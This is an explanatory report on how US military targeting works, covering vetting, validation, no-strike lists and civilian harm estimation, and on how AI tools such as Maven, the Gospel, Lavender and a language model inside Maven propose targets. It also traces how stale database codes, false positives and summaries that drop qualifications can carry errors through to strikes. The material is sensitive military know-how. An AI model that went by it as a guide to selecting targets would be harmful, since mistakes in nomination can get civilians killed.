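# How AI target nomination interacts with no-strike lists and civilian harm estimation

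## How a military target is chosen and checked

Targeting is the work of deciding what a military force will attack and how. In the armed forces of the United States and its allies, it is largely office work done by intelligence analysts, weapons specialists, planners and lawyers. They produce a ranked list of places, objects and people to attack, and a commander approves it. They also keep a no-strike list of schools, hospitals, embassies and similar places that the force may not attack unless those places lose their protection. Before a strike, they estimate the harm it would do to civilians nearby, which is called collateral damage estimation.

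Target nomination means proposing something for attack, together with the intelligence that supports the proposal. People did this work for a long time, but machines can now do part of it. Armed forces now also get proposals from software that combines satellite images, intercepts and databases, from image recognition, from models that score individuals, and from language models. The US military had most of the checks that follow nomination in writing by 2009, for nominations that analysts made by hand. Whether these checks still catch a mistake depends on what each one examines and what it accepts from the previous step without examining it.

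### From a proposal to a strike

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual for all the US military services, is the best public description of the whole sequence. It divides the work into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, the choice of weapons, the commander's decision, the strike, and the assessment afterwards. Staffs can run several phases at once.

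Suppose an analyst suspects that a walled compound at the edge of a town is an ammunition depot. The suspicion should come from studying the enemy as a system. Analysts work out how the enemy's air defence or fuel supply, for example, functions and which parts it could least do without, and they focus on the compound because of what depends on it. The analyst nominates the compound for development and opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that holds the intelligence, plans and legal notes under one identification number. The folder has to meet set standards in three stages (basic, intermediate, advanced). Once it meets the intermediate standard, the compound joins a list of candidates.

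Next, in target vetting, intelligence agencies check that the facts in the folder are accurate and current. In target validation, a board or similar body checks that an attack would be lawful, fit the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when and how a force may fire) and serve the campaign. A compound that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some limit applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. The army, navy or air commander who wants it struck then puts it forward for a given period, a step the Joint Chiefs also call nomination. Staff merge these requests into one ranked list and draw a cut line where the aircraft and munitions will probably run out.

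Weapons specialists choose a bomb, a fuze and an angle of attack for the compound. The estimate of civilian harm depends on these choices because a different bomb or fuze endangers a different area. The US method for estimating this harm has five levels, and only the last counts expected casualties. If the expected harm exceeds the criteria for the region, the Secretary of Defense or the president decides whether to strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that casualty figures alone must not determine the decision. A lawyer reviews the choice of target and forces, the commander approves, amends or rejects the ranked list, and a unit receives its orders. After the strike, analysts review what the weapons hit and with what effect, a step called battle damage assessment, and may recommend another attack.

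A long time can pass between the first entry in a target's folder and the strike. The Joint Chiefs want the intelligence agencies to have another chance to object before the commander decides, especially if the target was validated long ago. Their separate instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01, 2015), sets an age limit on the images used for an estimate, which should be no more than 90 days old. A commander can extend this limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change in the area. However, a footnote specifies that the limit does not set a schedule for refreshing the database. An analyst can therefore comply by using an image from last month while relying on a record of the building's use that nobody has updated in years.

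### Vetting and validation

Vetting and validation are separate reviews of a proposed target. The Joint Staff briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) summarizes each as a question. In vetting, the intelligence review, the question is "Does the intelligence support?" In validation, the effects and legal review, it is whether attacking the target will further the commander's objectives.

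Vetting the compound means checking whether the folder gives the right location, whether the site is a depot, what stands next to it, and what intelligence the agencies would lose if it were destroyed. The agencies then vote. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, they include the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

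Validation relies on the vetting result, so only vetting has a real chance of catching an error in the facts about a target. If an ammunition depot has closed and a clinic has moved in, but the target folder still describes a depot, the validation board will conclude that the target is lawful and that destroying it helps the campaign. That conclusion would be correct if the folder were accurate.

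Vetting is optional. The 2009 briefing lists it as a regular stage, but by 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described it as something a commander may start for targets that analysts could easily mistake for something else, or that may serve civilians as well as the military. They warned against vetting everything, and the commander does not have to follow the agencies' answers. This approach makes some sense, because analysts who vet obvious targets have less time for doubtful ones. But someone must first notice that a target is doubtful, and analysts have no reason to question one whose outdated record shows no problem.

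The estimate of civilian harm also now starts from an identification somebody else made. In 2009 the Joint Staff listed five questions to answer before any attack. The first was whether the person asking can positively identify the object, which means being reasonably certain that it is a lawful military target. The others were who and what lies within the weapon's reach, whether another weapon or method would spare them, how many civilians the attack would kill or injure, and whether that is excessive or needs a higher commander's decision. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff rewrote the first question, reasoning that identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who makes the estimate. This is a reasonable division of labour. The unit that carries out the strike must check the identification again, but how much that adds depends on what its people can see from where they are.

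### Strikes decided in minutes

Everything so far describes deliberate targeting, in which staff plan a strike ahead of time. Dynamic targeting deals with targets found during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours, and can end in a strike within minutes. Its six steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. During "fix", sensors confirm what the object is and where it is. Most of the other checks happen in the "target" step, when operations staff validate the target, compare it with the no-strike and restricted lists, choose a weapon, estimate the civilian harm and obtain approval.

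In dynamic targeting, the law and the requirement to estimate civilian harm formally still apply, but each target has a thinner file and fewer people review it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour but acknowledge that these targets "might not be characterized to the same level of detail". Vetting is not a separate step, and validation no longer requires a board. When one aircraft carries both sensors and weapons, its crew can complete every step from finding the target to assessing the strike by themselves, with a much shorter approval process.

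Some targets struck at short notice already have full files. Staff can prepare a folder on a mobile missile launcher and wait for someone to locate it, which makes it an "on-call" target. Known targets that were not selected for the current period also have files. For an unanticipated target, which is on no list, staff must build the whole argument on the spot. Commanders may also accept more risk to civilians when a target is urgent enough; the Joint Chiefs' example is enemy weapons of mass destruction in a major war. If the search during dynamic targeting shows that an object is not a target, staff can add it to the no-strike list.

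### The three legal duties

Under the duty of **distinction**, a force may direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a school, which becomes a military objective when enemy troops take up position in it and may stop being one if they leave. They also count objects that sustain a war as military objectives, an American reading that goes beyond the explicit wording of the treaties.

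**Proportionality** protects civilians near a lawful target. A force may not attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage it expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates. The law sets no numerical ratio. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so lawyers judge the decision by what the commander could expect beforehand, and the actual death toll does not settle whether the attack was lawful.

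The third duty, **precautions in attack**, is set out mainly in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and refrain from any attack they expect to be disproportionate. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Because Article 57 makes checking a legal obligation, a staff that bombs a clinic in the honest belief that it is a depot must still account for how it checked the target.

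The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Its own rules contain close equivalents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require all feasible precautions, defined as those that are practicable given "information reasonably available at the time". It is debatable, for example, whether a newer image in another agency's archive counts as reasonably available.

Article 57 places these duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, and states are responsible for the conduct of their forces. The 2015 instruction is broader, giving commanders, observers, air battle managers, weapons operators, intelligence analysts and targeting staff an "inherent responsibility" to locate and identify targets accurately and to look for protected places nearby. A program that nominates a compound has no legal duties, and using one does not reduce the duties of the people involved.

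### Who does what in the US system

The regional command, such as Central Command in the Middle East, has much of the responsibility. Under the 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the regional commander approves the region's no-strike list and should appoint a single coordinator to manage it. The command also sets the procedures for positive identification and issues guidance on estimating civilian harm.

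The no-strike list must be stored in the target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which is the official US record of foreign facilities. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs the database and supplies much of its data on protected places. One of the agency's divisions maintains the data on religious, cultural, diplomatic, educational and other sites, and its medical intelligence centre maintains the data on hospitals and clinics. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency provides images and the outlines and measurements its analysts take from them. It also works with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which produces the population tables used to estimate casualties.

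At headquarters, the targeting staff come from two directorates. Intelligence officers build the target folders, coordinate vetting with the national agencies and maintain the no-strike list. Operations officers manage the joint and restricted target lists and the rules of engagement. Different offices therefore maintain the target lists and the no-strike list, and a joint targeting board is supposed to make sure that staff keep both up to date. A lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement at every level of command, but the commander makes the decision.

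### Which of the rules are public

CJCSI 3160.01 governs both the no-strike list and the estimate of civilian harm, and the public can read two versions of it. One is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), which replaced two separate documents from 2007. The other is version B, from December 2015, which the Joint Staff did not intend for the public but which was released under the Freedom of Information Act. Version C is classified, according to Defense Daily. Version D, from May 2021, has limited release. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (August 2026) lists version E among its references, so the most recent public text is three versions behind that one.

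The numbers in it may well have changed since, but the sequence looks stable. The Joint Targeting School still teaches target development, vetting, validation, weapons, collateral damage estimation, the commander's decision and assessment in roughly that order, in a ten-day course. The course spends one hour each on the law of war and collateral damage estimation, though analysts who make the estimates need a separate qualification.

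The public has only partial access to other US documents. A copy of CJCSI 3370.01, the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction on developing targets, is online and includes an enclosure on vetting and validation. *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the detailed guide to fast strikes from ALSSA, a doctrine office that the services share, has restricted distribution. Reading current joint publications online requires an official access card, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine chart (2025).

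Most public targeting doctrine is American, so an account based on open documents leans towards American practice as it is meant to work. Some other doctrine is public too. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE, published *Collateral Damage Estimation* in 2014, and NATO has a public targeting doctrine from 2021. The allies do not fully agree on what a target is. NATO defines it as any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal means to create an effect. The United States ties the term to a function that the target performs for the enemy. It entered a reservation and kept the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO operations.

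## How AI systems propose targets

An analyst who nominates a target by hand starts with a suspicion and looks for evidence. AI tools often present a candidate first, already marked on a map, and the analyst has to agree or disagree with it. Image recognition, software that combines many sources, models that score people, and language models make different kinds of mistakes, but press accounts of "AI targeting" often treat these tools as one technology.

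The main American example is the Maven Smart System, a data-fusion system from the US software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have software look through drone video because analysts could not keep up with the footage. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that five people could watch one screen all day and still miss a lot. Every US combatant command now has the system. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, signed a memo that made Maven a programme of record, which gives it a permanent place in the budget, and pushed all the services to adopt it by September.

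After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, as O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. By the White House's count, which Klare (2026) gives in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the total passed 13,000 in 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air-defence targets. The software may not have produced all of these targets. The US military had been compiling targets in Iran for decades, and Manson says that the first day's thousand need not have been due to AI. She puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before Palantir added language models and 5,000 a day afterwards, as reported by GZERO Media (2026). Those figures are for targets the system could process, not targets it found or aircraft hit.

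### Recognising objects in images

Project Maven began with computer vision. Engineers train a neural network on pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object and labeled it. Given a new picture, the network draws its own boxes, each with a category such as "tank" and a confidence score. Someone sets a threshold, and the screen shows only the boxes that score above it. If the software also has the camera's position and angle, it can convert a box into coordinates.

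In a 2020 US Army exercise in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). A tank suits this method well because it is military by nature, so recognising it nearly settles whether a force may attack it. Buildings are much harder, since a depot and a clinic can have the same roof. A building's use determines whether it is a lawful target, and a picture shows that use only indirectly, through fences, entrances, vehicles or a painted playground. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the US military uses its AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed sites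 already on a list.

The first deployment, in Somalia at the end of 2017, went badly. The software judged each frame of drone video separately, so the boxes it drew around objects flickered on and off whenever it missed an object in a frame. Manson describes this in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software also marked nearly everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using it. They started using it again after the project sent a specialist to work beside them, and during a live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Even so, more than half of the detections in this early period were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026).

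Even a good detector can have an error rate like that. Suppose a set of satellite pictures contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector that finds 90 of the launchers and mislabels only 1 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles will mark 90 + 99 = 189 objects as launchers. Just over half of them are something else. The share of false detections grows as the target becomes rarer, and lowering the threshold to catch the last ten launchers would add more of them.

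The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and in bad weather or poor visibility this fell below 30 per cent. The figures describe software from 2024 or earlier, and engineers have retrained and replaced such models many times since. They were also never very informative, because one percentage covers both missing a tank, which loses the force a target, and mistaking a lorry for a tank, which may get the driver killed. For a rough comparison with another army, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets on the Ukrainian front because they are camouflaged, and that it works better against targets in the open.

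Newer public measurements are scarce. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, has since written formal evaluation criteria and a standard "model card", a short document that describes a model. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has accredited two models against these criteria, one of them Maven's. This improves the procedure but gives outsiders no figures to compare with those from 2024.

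The confidence score can be less accurate than the category. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental targeting program that was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. Simpson blamed the training data, because the engineers had trained the program on one kind of view and tested it on another. A confidence score measures how well a picture matches what the network learned, and it can stay high while accuracy falls if new pictures differ from the training pictures. An operator who sees "90%" beside a box cannot tell from the screen that this has happened.

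The typical mistake is to confuse similar objects. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the NGA, argues for far wider use of computer vision but concedes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that targeting requires more of it than ordinary analysis does. An analyst counting vehicles may only need to know that something is a tank, whereas someone who wants to attack it may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, because the difference can have legal consequences and affect escalation. Images labelled in that much detail are hard to get, and they become outdated as the enemy modifies its equipment and puts out decoys. When US staff began helping Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms had not been adapted to snow or to tanks, and engineers retrained them overnight on the Russian column heading for Kyiv.

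### Combining sources and ranking sites

A detector works on one picture at a time. The Maven Smart System puts the detector's results on a single map with other military data from more than 179 feeds, including satellite and drone pictures, radar, intercepted communications, and written reports. The software must give each item a place and a time, then match items that come from the same object, such as a radar signal and a photographed vehicle that both belong to one launcher. Matched items become one entry. A commander can sort the entries, ask for all missile batteries or all radar stations, and rank them by importance.

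Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests an approach and munitions, so that an officer can go from a target to an order by clicking through one program. Officers previously had to consult eight or nine systems. Breaking Defense (2025) reported the NGA's director as saying that in one exercise a unit cut the time from first sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. Much of this gain comes from connecting databases, which is not really AI but also leaves people less time to check targets.

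The typical error at this step is that the new system inherits an outdated label. For example, a target database may still list a compound as a depot after a clinic has moved in. The fusion software adds a recent photograph, a radar return and an intercepted call from the same street to that entry. The screen now shows four sources for the compound, three of them recent, but only the oldest concerns what the building is for. An analyst could easily mistake the newer sources for corroboration of the label. The same data would look much weaker in a plain list with a date beside the word "depot".

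The target database is likely to contain outdated records because each site has its own numbered record, which an agency must keep current. Before the attack on Iran, the volume of targets may have overwhelmed the Central Command staff who did this work, according to a person familiar with the process interviewed for a Washington Post story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. Planners also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack. The school in Minab that a US missile hit on the first day had a military code in data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026), which cited people who knew the inquiry's preliminary findings. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, has long said that the biggest challenge is giving the model accurate, current data.

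Ranking does not correct this. A list sorted by importance puts a supposed naval headquarters above a supposed fuel store whether or not either record is right, so a mislabelled site that sounds important gets struck early. Matching can also fail when the software merges reports about two neighbouring buildings into one entry. A long campaign can also run out of well-documented targets. By July 2026 the head of Central Command was telling Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites. Any further targets then have to come from newer entries with less information behind them.

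The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), Israel's system for nominating sites, reviews surveillance data for buildings and equipment that seem to belong to the enemy. It recommends them to a human analyst, who may pass them on for attack. Before the war in Gaza, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked. In November 2023, Yuval Abraham published interviews about the system with current and former intelligence officers in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine. The article's title, *"A mass assassination factory"*, is a phrase from one of the officers. The officers said that a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it, and that the army judged its staff by how many targets they produced.

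The Israeli military says that the Gospel extracts intelligence quickly and automatically and recommends targets to a researcher, and that the goal is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. This is a sensible goal if the researcher works independently. If the researcher sees the recommendation first, agreeing is easy, so a high match rate could mean either that the machine is accurate or that people defer to it. The public record contains no measured error rate for the Gospel that would help distinguish these explanations.

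### Scoring people by their data

Lavender, another Israeli system, nominates people. The main source on it is Abraham's *'Lavender'* (+972 Magazine, April 2024), which draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. By their account, the system starts with data on people the army already counts as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A learning program finds features these people share, then looks for them among the rest of Gaza's population, which Israel has under mass surveillance. Everyone gets a score from 1 to 100. Abraham also cites a book on such systems by the head of Israel's signals-intelligence unit, which gives examples of useful features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

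A score becomes a nomination when officers choose a cut-off. Early in the war the system marked as many as 37,000 people, but one officer explained that the number kept changing as the army moved the cut-off. The length of the list therefore depended on a policy decision as much as on the data. At the cut-off, one point on the scale separates a suspect from a non-suspect, and the list does not show that difference.

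This method can wrongly flag people because of their associations. In peacetime, members of an armed group share phones, families, streets and workplaces with people who do not fight, and in war, people in Gaza move house. The officers said that the system sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Some of these errors came from the training data. One source said that the staff who trained the system used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the examples, so it learned to look for similar people. Unlike an error caused by a blurred image, this kind of error can occur even when all the data about a person is correct.

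According to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that the system was right in about 90 per cent of cases, and the army then approved the use of its lists. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. The real number could be lower or higher, because a rate measured at one cut-off does not apply to another. The check measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil administration, so a person could be affiliated with it and still be a civilian under the law. The officers said that after the approval they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to make sure that it belonged to a man.

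In its reply to the 2024 report, the Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said the result was not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and check it against the legal definitions and the army's directives.

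Some of this disagreement is about words, since a database that cross-references sources and attaches a score to each person would fit both descriptions. The important disagreement is about how thoroughly analysts checked the names. If they fully examined each one independently, Lavender provided leads, whatever its error rate, but if they spent 20 seconds on a name, the score was in practice the nomination and nearly the decision. The officers and the army contradict each other on this point, and no outside body has had access to the records that could settle it.

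### Searching, summarising and drafting with a language model

Palantir added Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic, to Maven in late 2024. With such a model, an analyst types a question, a search tool finds documents that seem relevant, and the model uses them to write an answer, such as a summary of reports on one site, a list of sites that meet some criterion, or draft text for a target file. According to Albergotti, Claude's role in Maven is to scan and summarise relevant documents quickly. Klare describes a wider use of the combined system, in which commanders generate target lists by type and rank them, and after a strike the system reviews the damage reports and produces new lists within minutes. The NGA's director at the time said in September 2025 that Maven would start sending commanders fully machine-generated intelligence by June 2026.

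When a model summarises reports for a target file, omissions are probably more dangerous than the invented facts people worry about most, because a reader may notice a strange claim but can't notice a missing one. For example, a report from 2014 might read, "A source of unknown reliability believes that the navy may be storing ammunition in the northern building." A model that summarises twenty such reports in a paragraph might write that the navy stores ammunition in the northern building. This leaves out the date, the "may" and the source's unknown reliability, which an analyst would need to decide whether to look again. If a second tool then uses the summary as its input, those qualifications are lost unless somebody opens the original.

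The search step can also fail without any sign. A document that the search tool misses has no effect on the answer, and the model cannot summarise information that nobody entered in the system. The wording of the question also matters, because language models tend to agree with the person asking. "Summarise the evidence that this is a depot" is likely to get a different answer from "What suggests that this is no longer a depot?"

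The same weakness suggests a good use for the tool, and Albergotti makes a version of this case. Human analysts missed public information about the school in Minab, including a business listing, that an ordinary internet search would have found. A language model instructed to look for contrary evidence on every site in a target list could do this thousands of times without fatigue. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, raises a practical objection. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. He also said that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up the existing type of error, in which nobody challenges a false assumption.

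### What Claude did in the Iran war

Accounts of Claude's role in the war differ, and several are less precise than they seem. The Washington Post reported that Maven, working with Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Other outlets repeated this, often writing that Claude did these things. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). Livingstone goes further and writes that Claude ranks targets semi-autonomously and drafts a legal justification for each strike, but gives no source.

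The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One (2026) objected to portraying Claude as a chatbot that picks targets, because it is only one part of a larger system. Manson similarly reported that language models do not find targets through computer vision but speed up the steps that lead to a decision. Central Command's spokesperson also told Manson that AI tools help generate points of interest.

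These accounts agree more than the headlines do if the parts of Maven are considered separately. In the Post's longer story, Maven suggests, locates and ranks targets. Detectors and databases can do all three without a language model, and the public reports don't show which suggestions passed through Claude. Claude probably did the reading, searching and summarising. It is unclear whether it also proposed sites that were on no earlier list, or ranked the targets.

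The term "point of interest" deserves some suspicion, though, because of how it was used in 2022. That year the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian equipment and passed the results to Ukraine as "points of interest" to avoid saying that the United States was choosing targets. The packages often contained an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location, and the corps sent 267 of them on one day, according to Kraus. The Ukrainians fired at many of these points, sometimes within seconds. In US doctrine, a point of interest differs from a target because it has no folder behind it. But for the person receiving it during a fast campaign, a point of interest with coordinates at the top of a ranked list may not be very different from a target.

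Anthropic will matter less over time because the US government barred it from military work after it refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI and other suppliers. In June 2026 a senior Pentagon official said that the military had used xAI's Grok model in strikes on Iran, according to *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. Models differ in how often they guess or omit information, so an error rate measured with one would not hold for its replacement.

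### What reaches the next step

All of these methods give reviewers roughly the same limited information. It includes coordinates, which are usually precise but do not show who is inside a building. It also includes a category, such as "launcher", "command post" or "operative". The category alone does not show whether it came from a detector that morning, a ten-year-old database entry or a pattern of phone calls.

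A proposed target may come with a confidence score. Detectors produce one, and so do models that score people, though that score is lost once a cut-off turns it into a name on a list. Old database entries typically have none. Scores from different methods do not mean the same thing, and no simple rule combines a 90 per cent image match with an undated record of a building's use. Pierson finds that the United States has little doctrine on how to handle such scores or on how uncertainty and error carry through into a finished intelligence product. Without that doctrine, the next person to handle the nomination has to make up a rule or ignore the score.

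In principle, a fused system keeps a better record of the sources behind a nomination than paper did, because the software tags every piece of data and a reviewer can trace it back to its origin, but reviewers may not do so in time. One army targeting officer, who was sceptical of the system at first, told Manson about eventually clicking "accept, accept, accept" as candidates came up, with little view of why the machine had flagged them. Manson also counted six points in the decision cycle at which a human used to act. By 2023 or 2024, Maven could replace the human at three of them and had reduced the human's role to supervision at a fourth. People still made the final decision to strike, but fewer people had examined the target package beforehand.

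## The no-strike list and how a proposed target is checked against it

Whether an analyst or a program proposed a target, staff must compare it with the latest no-strike list before anyone attacks it. Enclosure C of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction sets out how commands make and use the list. Staff build most of it by searching the target database for every record in a country that carries certain codes, such as those for hospitals, schools and embassies. They save the result under a name like "AFGHANISTAN, CAT I NSL" and then add or remove places by hand. The law protects a school even if it isn't on the list, but the comparison can find only schools recorded in the right location and under the right code.

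### How a place gets on the list

Before a place can go on the no-strike list, someone has to notice it and report it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give this job to nearly everyone involved, including intelligence agencies, the military services, allies and other government departments. They consider organisations outside the Defense Department especially important, and tell commands to expect reports by fax, phone, email or personal visit. A good report includes a date, a name, coordinates and their accuracy, an outline of the grounds and, if known, how many people are there and when they work. Commands should also ask how long the occupants expect to stay, which matters for places such as refugee camps.

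An analyst then records the place in the database with an identification number, a five-digit code for its function, a centre point and the corner points of its boundary. The position has to be as accurate as a target's, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff rank the acceptable sources for it. Coordinates from images with a resolution of only five or ten metres are too rough for the software that estimates civilian harm, so analysts should use them only to find the place on a better image. Requests for a new entry go to the analysis centre responsible for that kind of site. The function code determines which centre that is, so a wrong code can also send the request to people who know little about the site.

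The Defense Intelligence Agency then verifies the entries, looking for coordinates that mark only the middle of a city, places listed under more than one number or name, numbers paired with the wrong names, and wrong function codes. A computer can find duplicates and mismatches by comparing records, but finding a wrong code takes someone who knows what the building is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let a command list a place before anyone has verified it, and call this prudent if the place is at risk. That seems right, since mistakenly protecting a target for a few days does less harm than leaving out a place where people may then be killed.

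The regional command's staff then review the list with lawyers, allied liaison officers and civil affairs officers, and the commander or a delegate approves it. Later reviews may cover only additions and deletions, "since entities on the original NSL were already verified". This saves a lot of work on a list with thousands of entries, but a mistake in the first version can remain through every later review without anyone opening the record.

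Units get the approved list mainly through the database. Those without a connection to it, including some allies, get the list by email, web page or military message. Commanders have to pass it down to every level, and planning systems can display it as a layer on a map. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that any delay in sending out changes to the list raises the risk of unintended harm.

### Two categories of protected place

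Category I contains the most sensitive places, in ten groups. These include embassies, religious and historical sites, the property of the United Nations and aid organisations, civilian and military hospitals, non-military schools, refugee camps, and prisons. The category also includes dams that could flood civilian areas, plants that could release poisons, and facilities that support astronauts. Category II covers housing and hotels, meeting places such as stadiums and theatres, public utilities and services, and food production and storage. Similar facilities can fall into different categories. A water treatment plant is in Category I because an attack might contaminate the supply, but a water tower is in Category II.

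A place in either category can lose its protection, so the categories matter mainly for deciding which places go on the list. Every no-strike list must start from a minimum set of codes, almost all of them Category I, such as 43410 for a hospital and 49610 for a primary or secondary school. The set does not include apartment blocks (49720) or restaurants (77140), though a command can add them. Analysts should still count an apartment block beside a target when they estimate civilian harm. But if a program nominates the apartment block itself as a command post, a list built from the minimum codes will not contain it, and the check will not flag it.

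The instructions for automatically generating no-strike lists cover only facilities with coordinates. People, organisations and computer networks can also be no-strike entities, but staff may have to enter them by hand. So for a nominated person, the automatic part of the check can only cover the person's location. It cannot show whether a scoring model has mistaken a civil defence worker for a fighter, which is the more likely mistake with such a model.

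### One database for targets and protected places

The no-strike list "must reside" in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which also holds records of the enemy's barracks, depots and headquarters. Each record has a function code, which largely determines whether a search for protected places returns it.

If a depot has become a clinic and nobody has changed the code in its record, an analyst who searches for depots will find the building, and one who searches for medical facilities will not. The wrong code creates a false target and leaves a protected place off the no-strike list. Different offices maintain the target list and the no-strike list, but the two are not separate safeguards for this building because both depend on the same code.

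Commands have to verify that nothing on the no-strike list is also on the target list or the restricted list, and to repeat the comparison whenever one of the lists changes. This catches contradictions, such as a hospital that one analyst listed as protected and another nominated as a barracks. The check misses the converted clinic because the clinic appears only on the target list.

Keeping both kinds of record in one database still makes some sense. If they were in separate databases, each with its own numbering, staff would have trouble establishing that two entries referred to the same building. With one database, the analyst who corrects the clinic's code corrects both lists at once, at least for later searches. But the shared record has no second source to check it against. A list of clinics from the health ministry, or from an aid organisation that works with it, would have different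 errors from a list compiled by military intelligence, and the differences would be worth examining.

The errors also spread beyond the two lists. The MIDB feeds hundreds of other military tools for intelligence, planning and operations, according to *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. If an officer finds the same label for a building in three of these tools, all three labels may well come from a single MIDB record.

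### Why entries go out of date

The simplest reason a no-strike list can be out of date is that people have to enter the updates by hand. GAO found in 2020 that the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) was more than twenty years old, relied heavily on people to update its records, and could not use machine learning or automation. It lacked room for all the information that forces needed and did not include publicly available information. The second gap is serious for a list of schools and clinics, which usually publicize their locations.

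Intelligence priorities determine where analysts spend their time. In a footnote to the 2009 version of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff explained that upkeep of the MIDB followed the priorities of a national analysis programme. A command could keep a no-strike list for a country outside those priorities, but could not count on equally detailed records. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs added guidance on the order in which analysts search for protected places. Where a target list already exists, analysts use it to direct the search. Where neither a target list nor a designated area of interest exists, they start with the national capital, then do the regional capitals, and then work down through cities of more than 250,000, 100,000 and 20,000 people to everywhere else.

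This order makes sense when people build the target list over years, because the protected places near known targets are most at risk. It fits less well with software that finds new targets during a war. A site that a detector first picked out this morning was not on the earlier target list, so analysts have had less reason to look for a school next door, especially if the site is outside a large city. The check against the no-strike list is therefore probably least reliable for the nominations that people have examined least.

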